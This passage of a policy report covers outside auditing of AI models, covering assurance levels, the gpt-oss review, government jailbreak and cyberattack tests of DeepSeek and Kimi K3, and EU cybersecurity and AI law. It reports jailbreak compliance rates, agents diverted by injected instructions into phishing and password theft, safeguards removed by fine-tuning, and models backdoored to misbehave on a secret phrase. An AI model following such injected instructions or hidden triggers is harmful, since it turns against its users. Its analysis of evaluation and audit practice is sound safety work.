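An AAL-1 audit can detect obvious gaps in safeguards and dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal. An AAL-2 audit can also detect carelessness and selective reporting, because the auditors repeat some of the company's tests. An AAL-3 audit should reveal most concealment, including undisclosed major training runs. An AAL-4 audit is meant to detect deliberate deception, even by a company with large resources and a strong motive to cheat.

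Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that AAL-1 would cost $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 $1 million or more, and the two highest levels several million dollars a year. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for the most capable AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

"Frontier AI Auditing" mentions the gpt-oss review as a promising example of outside scrutiny but doesn't assign it an assurance level. METR's part seems to fall short of AAL-1, since it reviewed documents and transcripts but reports no tests of its own. SecureBio's tests bring the combined work closer to that level, but the reviewers had to accept OpenAI's account of what it had done and did not examine how the company makes decisions.

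### Full access to the weights, none to the records

In this scheme, auditors' access to a model and their access to the company behind it increase roughly together. Publishing weights increases access to the model but not to the company. Anyone who downloads gpt-oss can inspect every parameter, a level of access that Brundage and colleagues reserve for AAL-3, but learns less about OpenAI's decisions than an AAL-1 auditor would.

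| What an auditor might want to examine | Lowest level that includes it | Available to anyone with the gpt-oss weights? |
|---|---|---|
| The model's answers to any number of questions | AAL-1 | Yes |
| The model without its safeguards | AAL-2 | Yes, after fine-tuning |
| All the weights | AAL-3 | Yes |
| Samples of the training data | AAL-2 | No |
| Records of the release decision | AAL-2 | No |
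| The company's other models and training runs | AAL-3 | No |

An overall level for gpt-oss would therefore be misleading. It would be clearer to rate separately what an outsider can learn about the model, its training and the company's decisions. Access to the weights matters most for checking a claim about what the model can do, but an auditor needs the data to check that OpenAI removed hazardous text before training.

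The paper on worst-case risks shows how hard it is to judge such filtering from a model's behaviour alone. OpenAI had removed hazardous text from gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved some other biology material. Yet after both models had similar extra training, gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, which had not had the same reduction.

Open release also changes which findings go out of date. A company can alter a hosted model at any time, so Brundage and colleagues want continuous monitoring. A downloaded file stays the same, and a checksum can confirm that it is the file an auditor examined. But the auditor's estimate of what the model can do may still become too low as people find better ways to use it.

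The most serious mismatch is in timing, because outsiders get full access only on release, when their findings can no longer prevent it. If an auditor finds a dangerous ability in a hosted model, the company can still restrict or withdraw the model, but OpenAI can't do this with gpt-oss. An open-weight developer therefore has more reason than a closed one to give auditors deep access before release.

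### Government tests of DeepSeek and Kimi

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluates Chinese open-weight models on government instructions rather than at a developer's request. In September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones, including gpt-oss, on 19 benchmarks. Some were public, and CAISI had built others privately with universities and federal agencies.

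When testers used a common jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get around refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. In another test, agents built on the DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. The diverted agents sent phishing emails and stole passwords in a simulation.

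These results are useful to a company choosing a model for an agent, but less useful for judging the risk from a determined attacker. OpenAI used extra training to eliminate almost all of gpt-oss's refusals, so resistance to jailbreaks offers little protection once someone has the weights. The ratio of 12 is also hard to interpret without the underlying rates, because it could mean 12% against 1% or 60% against 5%.

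CAISI didn't need DeepSeek's approval, which removes one of the main weaknesses of the gpt-oss review. But CAISI still has a stake in the result, because it is part of the US government, which wants American AI to lead. The announcement quotes the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, as saying that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". Outsiders can download the DeepSeek models and repeat the public benchmarks, but not the private ones without the questions.

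Developers and governments can reach different conclusions about the same model. In May 2026, the US government's CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading models. DeepSeek's technical paper put the gap at three to six months, according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. Each estimate favors the side that made it, but the choice of benchmarks could also produce the difference without any bias.

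In July 2026, CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that it was well behind the newest leading models at cyberattacks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on a test of exploiting software faults, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%. The American models gained the ability to run any code they chose on the target in 20 of the 41 tasks, and Kimi K3 did so in none.

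The evaluators had switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability. This is a fair comparison of capability, but it overstates the practical difference for an attacker, because ordinary users of the American models face those safeguards and someone who runs Kimi K3 on his own computers does not.

TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Kimi K3 also completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts. With only ten attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. The evaluators gave the model initial access to the network, and UK AISI notes that its simulated networks lack the active defenders a real company might have.

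Such evaluations can still miss dangers that the testers don't think to look for. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warns that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations don't detect. A model from any country could do the same if its developer trained it to misbehave only when given a secret phrase.

### What a model card lets an outsider check

Readers can test many of the statements in the gpt-oss model card themselves, whereas they have to take most of a closed model's card on trust. However, the statements supporting the main safety claim for gpt-oss are among the hardest to check.

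| Statement in the gpt-oss card | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|
| Scores on public tests of mathematics, science and programming | Most of it, by running the tests with the same settings |
| The unmodified model usually refuses harmful requests | The general pattern, with other prompts |
| The fine-tuned model stays below High | Only indirectly, with different training; OpenAI kept its fine-tuned models and training software |
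| The model does worse than experts on unpublished lab procedures | Very little without the questions |
| OpenAI removed hazardous text before training | Only traces in the model's behaviour |
| The Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests | Nothing about the discussion or any disagreement |

The card includes unfavorable results. Both models were worse than o4-mini at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. In one test, gpt-oss-120b resisted 78% of attempts, compared with 92% for o4-mini. Companies that build products on gpt-oss can use these results to decide where they need extra safeguards.

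The card also shows how much a safety score depends on the test. On OpenAI's standard requests for non-violent illegal advice, gpt-oss-120b gave no unsafe answers. On a newer set with longer and more realistic conversations, it avoided them only 69% of the time. If OpenAI had published only the older test, readers would have had no reason to suspect the lower score. Language models graded both sets, so grading errors may also affect the scores.

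Reviewers need to check which version of gpt-oss each result comes from. Wallace and colleagues tested a nearly finished version, while OpenAI's model card reports results from the released one. They expect the two to have similar abilities but warn that the figures are not exactly comparable. Someone who repeats one of the paper's tests on the public weights and gets a slightly different score has therefore not necessarily found an error.

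### What a release decision can rest on

OpenAI acknowledges that the model's cybersecurity scores probably understate its abilities, because better tools or methods could raise them. Wallace and colleagues list possible improvements, including larger training sets, teams of cooperating agents and restoring documents that OpenAI had removed. They tried some less demanding methods, such as choosing among several attempts, and found little benefit. This makes a large, easy gain less likely, but only from the methods they tried.

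A developer who can't recall a model therefore needs a margin below the danger threshold. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a score of 50 and the best attack so far raises its score to 42. If better methods add four points a year, the downloaded copies will reach the threshold in two years. How large the margin must be depends on how fast the methods improve, which nobody can predict reliably, and on how well society can defend itself by then.

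Comparing a new model with existing open ones seems to avoid this problem, since better methods would help attackers with the old models too. OpenAI gave this comparison more weight than in earlier releases because it can't intervene after releasing weights. The comparison is a reasonable measure of what one release adds, but it can justify a dangerous series of releases. Suppose every developer accepts an increase of up to three points over the best open model, and the danger threshold is 15 points away. Five releases could reach the threshold even though each passed the comparison.

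Wallace and colleagues give the same warning and advise developers to consider the absolute risk as well. The baseline has already moved. UK AISI reports, in *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026), that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 got as far in a simulated network attack as a leading closed model released less than seven months earlier. A comparison that made gpt-oss look like a small step in 2025 would now make it look insignificant, although its abilities have not changed.

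Hosting a model for a while before publishing its weights would give outsiders time to find problems. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 online on 16 July 2026 and planned to release the weights by 27 July. Government evaluators published their first results on 23 July, leaving four days to act on them before that deadline. Unless Moonshot had shared the weights privately, the evaluators also couldn't fine-tune the model the way OpenAI had with gpt-oss. A longer delay, with early access to the weights for a few outside testers, would allow a stronger test while the developer could still change its plans.

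The gpt-oss decision was easier than later ones may be, because OpenAI could argue that even a well-funded attacker would not raise the model to High capability. Wallace and colleagues expect that even small open models may eventually reach that level. Developers would then have to keep the weights private unless they could show that safeguards survive fine-tuning or that society has become better at withstanding the harm. No method has yet made safeguards survive fine-tuning by a capable attacker.

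## European Union law: when self-assessment is enough

OpenAI decided for itself how much outside review gpt-oss should get. For products sold in the European Union, two laws set a minimum. The Cyber Resilience Act (2024) covers the cybersecurity of software and connected hardware. The AI Act (2024) covers other risks from AI as well, such as unfair decisions about people. Both laws let most suppliers assess their own products, and both are more lenient towards open-source software.

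### Manufacturers, stewards and contributors

The Cyber Resilience Act applies to software that someone supplies commercially for users to run themselves. A program that runs only on the supplier's servers usually falls outside the Act, according to the law firm Orrick's summary of the official guidance, *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). A person's duties under the Act depend on their role.

| Role | Who has it | Main duties |
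|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Anyone who commercially supplies a product under their own name | Assess the risks, meet the security requirements, repair vulnerabilities for at least five years in most cases, and declare that the product complies |
| Open-source steward | An organisation that gives lasting support to open-source software meant for commercial use and keeps it viable | Write a security policy, cooperate with authorities and report some attacks |
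| Contributor | Anyone who supplies code to open-source software that others control | None |

The Act doesn't apply to a volunteer who makes no money from the software, even if she controls the project's releases and so is more than a contributor. She can't be a steward either, because only organisations can. The European Commission confirms that stewards don't pay fines for breaking the rules. Manufacturers risk fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to *Cyber Resilience Act*, a guide by the software company noze.

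The line between free and commercial software is not always obvious. *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)*, a European Commission draft from March 2026, gives examples. A developer who asks for donations stays outside the Act, but one who gives security updates only to donors is in effect charging a price. A company that sells one version of its program and gives away another is a manufacturer for the first and may be a steward for the second. Orrick's summary of the final guidance, which the Commission adopted in July, has the same rules on paid and free versions and on donations that amount to a price.

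Most open-source projects have no steward, according to the Open Regulatory Compliance Working Group, which helps projects prepare for the Act and is cited in heise online's *Cyber Resilience Act*. It is also unclear how much support an organisation must give to count as a steward. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance* criticises the Commission for not exempting organisations that help only incidentally.

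The Act may not cover model weights published without a program. It defines software as computer code, and the draft guidance describes code as instructions for a computer, but a safetensors file contains numbers and no instructions. If a company sells a program with the weights inside, the weights are part of a product that the company has to secure.

### What a company owes for code it did not write

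A manufacturer must exercise due diligence when it builds in other people's components, including free ones whose authors have no duties. The European Union suggests four checks, of which a manufacturer should consider one or more, depending on the risk:

- whether the component carries the CE mark, the sign that a manufacturer has declared a product compliant
- whether it gets regular security updates
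- whether public databases list vulnerabilities in it
- whether it passes further security tests

The first check doesn't work for a volunteer's library, because only manufacturers may use the CE mark. The third is easy but provides weak evidence on its own, since the 25-project audit found no sign of earlier security work in the 12 projects without published vulnerabilities. For a library that opens files from strangers, a careful company would run its own tests with malformed files, because such tests revealed most of the serious faults in ExecuTorch.

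A manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component must report it to the maintainer and deal with it in its own product. If it writes a fix, it must share the code. Orrick notes that the manufacturer does not become responsible for making the component itself comply with the Act. The maintainer can ignore the fix, in which case the manufacturer has to keep its own repaired copy or stop using the component.

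### Who may assess their own product

Under self-assessment, which the Act calls internal control, the manufacturer prepares technical documentation, declares on its sole responsibility that the product meets the requirements, and adds the CE mark. Nobody outside the company has to approve the declaration, although authorities can demand the documentation later.

The Act requires more for "important" products, which it divides into two classes, and for "critical" ones.

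| Product | Closed source | Open source |
|---|---|---|
| Not on any list | Self-assessment | Self-assessment |
| Important, class I, such as browsers, password managers and malware scanners | Self-assessment only if the manufacturer fully applies recognised standards or a certification scheme | Self-assessment if the technical documentation is public |
| Important, class II, such as firewalls and hypervisors | Outside body or certification scheme | Self-assessment if the technical documentation is public |
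| Critical, such as smartcards | Certification scheme or outside body | The same as for closed source |

A product's core function alone determines its class, so an agent that contains a browser is not classified as a browser. A program that scans model files for malware would probably be in class I, and one that isolates an AI agent in a virtual machine could be in class II. The lists include general-purpose assistants for smart homes but not AI agents as such, so a company could probably sell an agent like OpenClaw without a third-party assessment, after assessing it itself. This treatment seems disproportionate, since an agent with its owner's passwords and email can do more damage than many listed products. The Commission can add categories to the lists.

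The outside assessors are called notified bodies. In one procedure, a notified body studies the documentation, examines samples of the product, runs tests and issues a certificate. The manufacturer must tell the notified body about later changes that could affect compliance. In another procedure, the notified body approves and monitors the manufacturer's quality system. That approval, like an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, mainly covers how the company works.

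Notified bodies must not have designed the product they assess or sell consultancy that conflicts with their independence. They nearly meet the definition of an independent external auditor, except that the manufacturer chooses and pays them. A manufacturer must not apply to two bodies at once, and each body must tell the others about certificates it refuses. These rules make it harder for manufacturers to shop around for a lenient body.

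If no standards exist, an outside body must examine closed products in class I. In its calendar, noze expected the first standards in the third quarter of 2026 and more by October 2027, only six weeks before the main duties begin.

### What the public documentation must contain

Under the open-source exception in Article 32(5), the manufacturer must publish the technical documentation by the time it first supplies the product. This includes the intended use, the design, the security risk assessment, the procedures for handling vulnerabilities and the test reports. That is far more than SafeAI had to provide for its voluntary badge.

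It is unclear whether manufacturers must publish the software bill of materials, an inventory of the product's components, or later versions of the documentation. The Act lists the bill of materials both as part of the documentation and as something an authority may request, so a manufacturer might argue that it need not publish it. The Act also requires manufacturers to keep the documentation up to date, but the exception mentions publication only at the time of the first supply. If manufacturers kept later versions of the documentation private, the public would have documentation only for the product as first supplied.

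The exception applies only if the product itself is open source. According to Orrick, anyone must be able to get the source code, and sharing it only with paying customers is not enough. A company that puts an open-source library into a closed password manager can't use the exception.

### Attestations that someone else can pay for

Article 25 allows the Commission to set up voluntary security attestation programmes for open-source software. These programmes would assess projects against some or all of the Act's requirements, mainly to help manufacturers with due diligence. Manufacturers, users and governments should be able to request or pay for an attestation, so volunteers would not have to.

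Suppose 100 companies use the same library and each spends three days checking it. That takes 300 days in total, and they probably repeat the same simple checks. If they shared the cost of one 30-day examination, it would take a tenth of the time and search much deeper, at least for that version.

The Act allows but does not require the Commission to create attestation programmes. Developers may assess their own software under such a programme, so an attestation could be anything from another self-assessment to an outside audit. Attestations are also not on the list of documents that create a legal presumption of compliance, though the Commission could base a programme on a certification scheme, which is on that list. In January 2026, Rico (2026) of the Eclipse Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, invited developers and lawyers to contribute to voluntary attestations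 through the Open Regulatory Compliance Working Group.

### Which duties apply in December 2026

Most of the Cyber Resilience Act does not apply yet.

| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| 11 June 2026 | Rules for appointing notified bodies |
| 11 September 2026 | Manufacturers' duty to report attacks |
| 11 December 2026 | Target date for member states to have enough notified bodies |
| 11 December 2027 | Everything else, including the security requirements, due diligence, self-assessment and stewards' security policies |

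Since September, a manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product must warn the authorities within 24 hours, give details within 72 hours and send a final report within 14 days of a fix. It must also inform affected users. For a severe incident, the final report is due a month after the detailed notification. These duties cover products already on the market as well as new ones.

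An incident counts as severe if it puts, or could put, malicious code into a product or a user's systems. Both LiteLLM attacks of 2026 fit this description, but the March attack came before the reporting duty began. The second came afterward, on 21 October, when an attacker released the malicious version 1.107.0. If LiteLLM's company counts as a manufacturer in the European Union, it had 24 hours from learning of that release to send its first warning.

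Stewards will also have to report some attacks. The article that gives them this duty is not among those that apply early, so on a plain reading the duty starts in December 2027.

Products already on sale by 11 December 2027 have to meet the security requirements only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards. A security fix normally doesn't count, but a new feature that gives attackers another way in does. Giving an agent access to email would probably qualify. The manufacturer would then have to reassess the product but, as Orrick notes, would not need to repeat tests of parts the change does not affect.

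### What open-source AI escapes under the AI Act

The AI Act has separate rules for AI systems, such as a program that ranks job applicants, and for the general-purpose models inside them. Article 2(12) exempts open-source systems unless they are high-risk, use a prohibited practice or fall under the transparency rules, for instance because they talk to people or generate realistic images. Suppliers of high-risk systems have the full set of duties, even if the code is public.

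Developers of open-source models are exempt from two of the four basic duties in Article 53. To qualify, they must publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use, and they must let people use, modify and pass on the model. A model may not qualify if its licence forbids some of these activities, even if its weights are easy to download.

| Duty of the model's developer | Ordinary model | Open-source model | Model with systemic risk, open or closed |
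|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| A policy for respecting copyright | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A public summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the Commission can also designate models below that level. The duties for models took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

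The AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to test them against attacks, but the tests can be internal or independent. Developers who sign the voluntary code of practice of July 2025 also agree to use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or they can't find qualified evaluators.

Suppliers of high-risk systems may usually carry out the assessment themselves. The main exceptions are AI in products that already need outside approval, such as medical devices, and some biometric systems, which need a notified body if the supplier has not applied recognised standards. The 2024 text set August 2026 as the start for most high-risk duties. The Commission proposed a postponement in November 2025, so companies should check the date in the current consolidated law.

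Under Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act, a high-risk AI product that meets that Act's requirements also meets the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, provided that the manufacturer's declaration covers them. The AI Act's assessment procedure normally applies. But if the Cyber Resilience Act classes the product as important or critical and requires an outside body to assess it, the manufacturer can't replace that assessment with the AI Act's internal procedure.

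### One library under both laws

Suppose a volunteer writes a free library for running language models. A foundation hosts it, pays for its test servers and coordinates its security work. A company builds the library into a closed-source program that ranks job applicants. The company sells the program to employers, who install it on their own computers. Ranking applicants is a high-risk use under the AI Act.

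| Who | Under the Cyber Resilience Act, once it fully applies | Under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteer | Nothing | Nothing |
| Foundation | Shows authorities its security policy if they ask, and reports attacks that involve its work | Nothing for supporting the library |
| Company | Gives customers a declaration and security instructions; shows authorities the technical documentation if they ask; reports attacks to authorities | Assesses and documents the whole system, gives employers instructions and shows authorities the evidence if they ask |

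If the company uses another developer's open-source model, that developer still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The company may get no technical information beyond what is public, so it has to test the model itself before it can support claims about the ranking.

Now suppose the company discovers that the library accepts a tensor larger than the memory set aside for it, like one of ExecuTorch's faults:

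1. It reports the fault to the volunteer.
2. It repairs its own product and sends the volunteer the code for the fix.
3. If attackers are already using the fault, it warns the authorities within 24 hours and tells affected customers what to do.
4. The volunteer decides whether to accept the fix, and other users of the library get it only if she does.

A program for ranking applicants is on neither of the Cyber Resilience Act's lists, and the AI Act allows internal assessment for this use. The company can therefore legally sell the program without an outside examination of the library, the model or the rankings. If the company instead sold a closed firewall containing the same library, the firewall would need outside assessment or certification, but the assessors might concentrate on other parts of the product.

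### Can public documentation replace an outside body?

The European Parliament and the Council accepted public documentation as a substitute for third-party assessment in the Cyber Resilience Act because they wanted to encourage open-source development, particularly by small companies and non-profit organisations. Transparency is also a good argument for the substitution. A notified body may publish its report only if the manufacturer agrees, so buyers of a closed firewall may see only the declaration and the CE mark. Buyers of an open-source firewall can read the risk assessment and test reports, compare them with the code and repeat the tests.

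But nobody is required to do any of this. SafeAI earned its badge with two answers that did not address the criteria, and Safetensors had public code and tests for months before auditors found that it accepted files with hidden extra data. A manufacturer also writes the documentation itself and may leave out attacks it never thought of.

The same legislators required an outside assessment for every closed class II product because of the greater risk. A fault in a hypervisor is just as dangerous when its source code is public, so the exception makes sense only if public scrutiny finds about as many faults as a notified body would. The Act doesn't require anyone to measure whether it does.

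Brundage and colleagues argue more broadly for outside auditors, though they write about leading AI companies rather than firewalls. Public documentation gives outsiders much of the access such auditors need, but it doesn't ensure that someone with the time and skill to use it will examine the product. Volunteers and researchers may do so for popular software, but for an obscure product the exception comes close to ordinary self-assessment.

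A compromise would keep the exception but require the public documentation to state who outside the project examined the product, which version they examined and how long they spent on it. Small manufacturers could truthfully write "nobody", and buyers would know when they needed to pay for an examination themselves.
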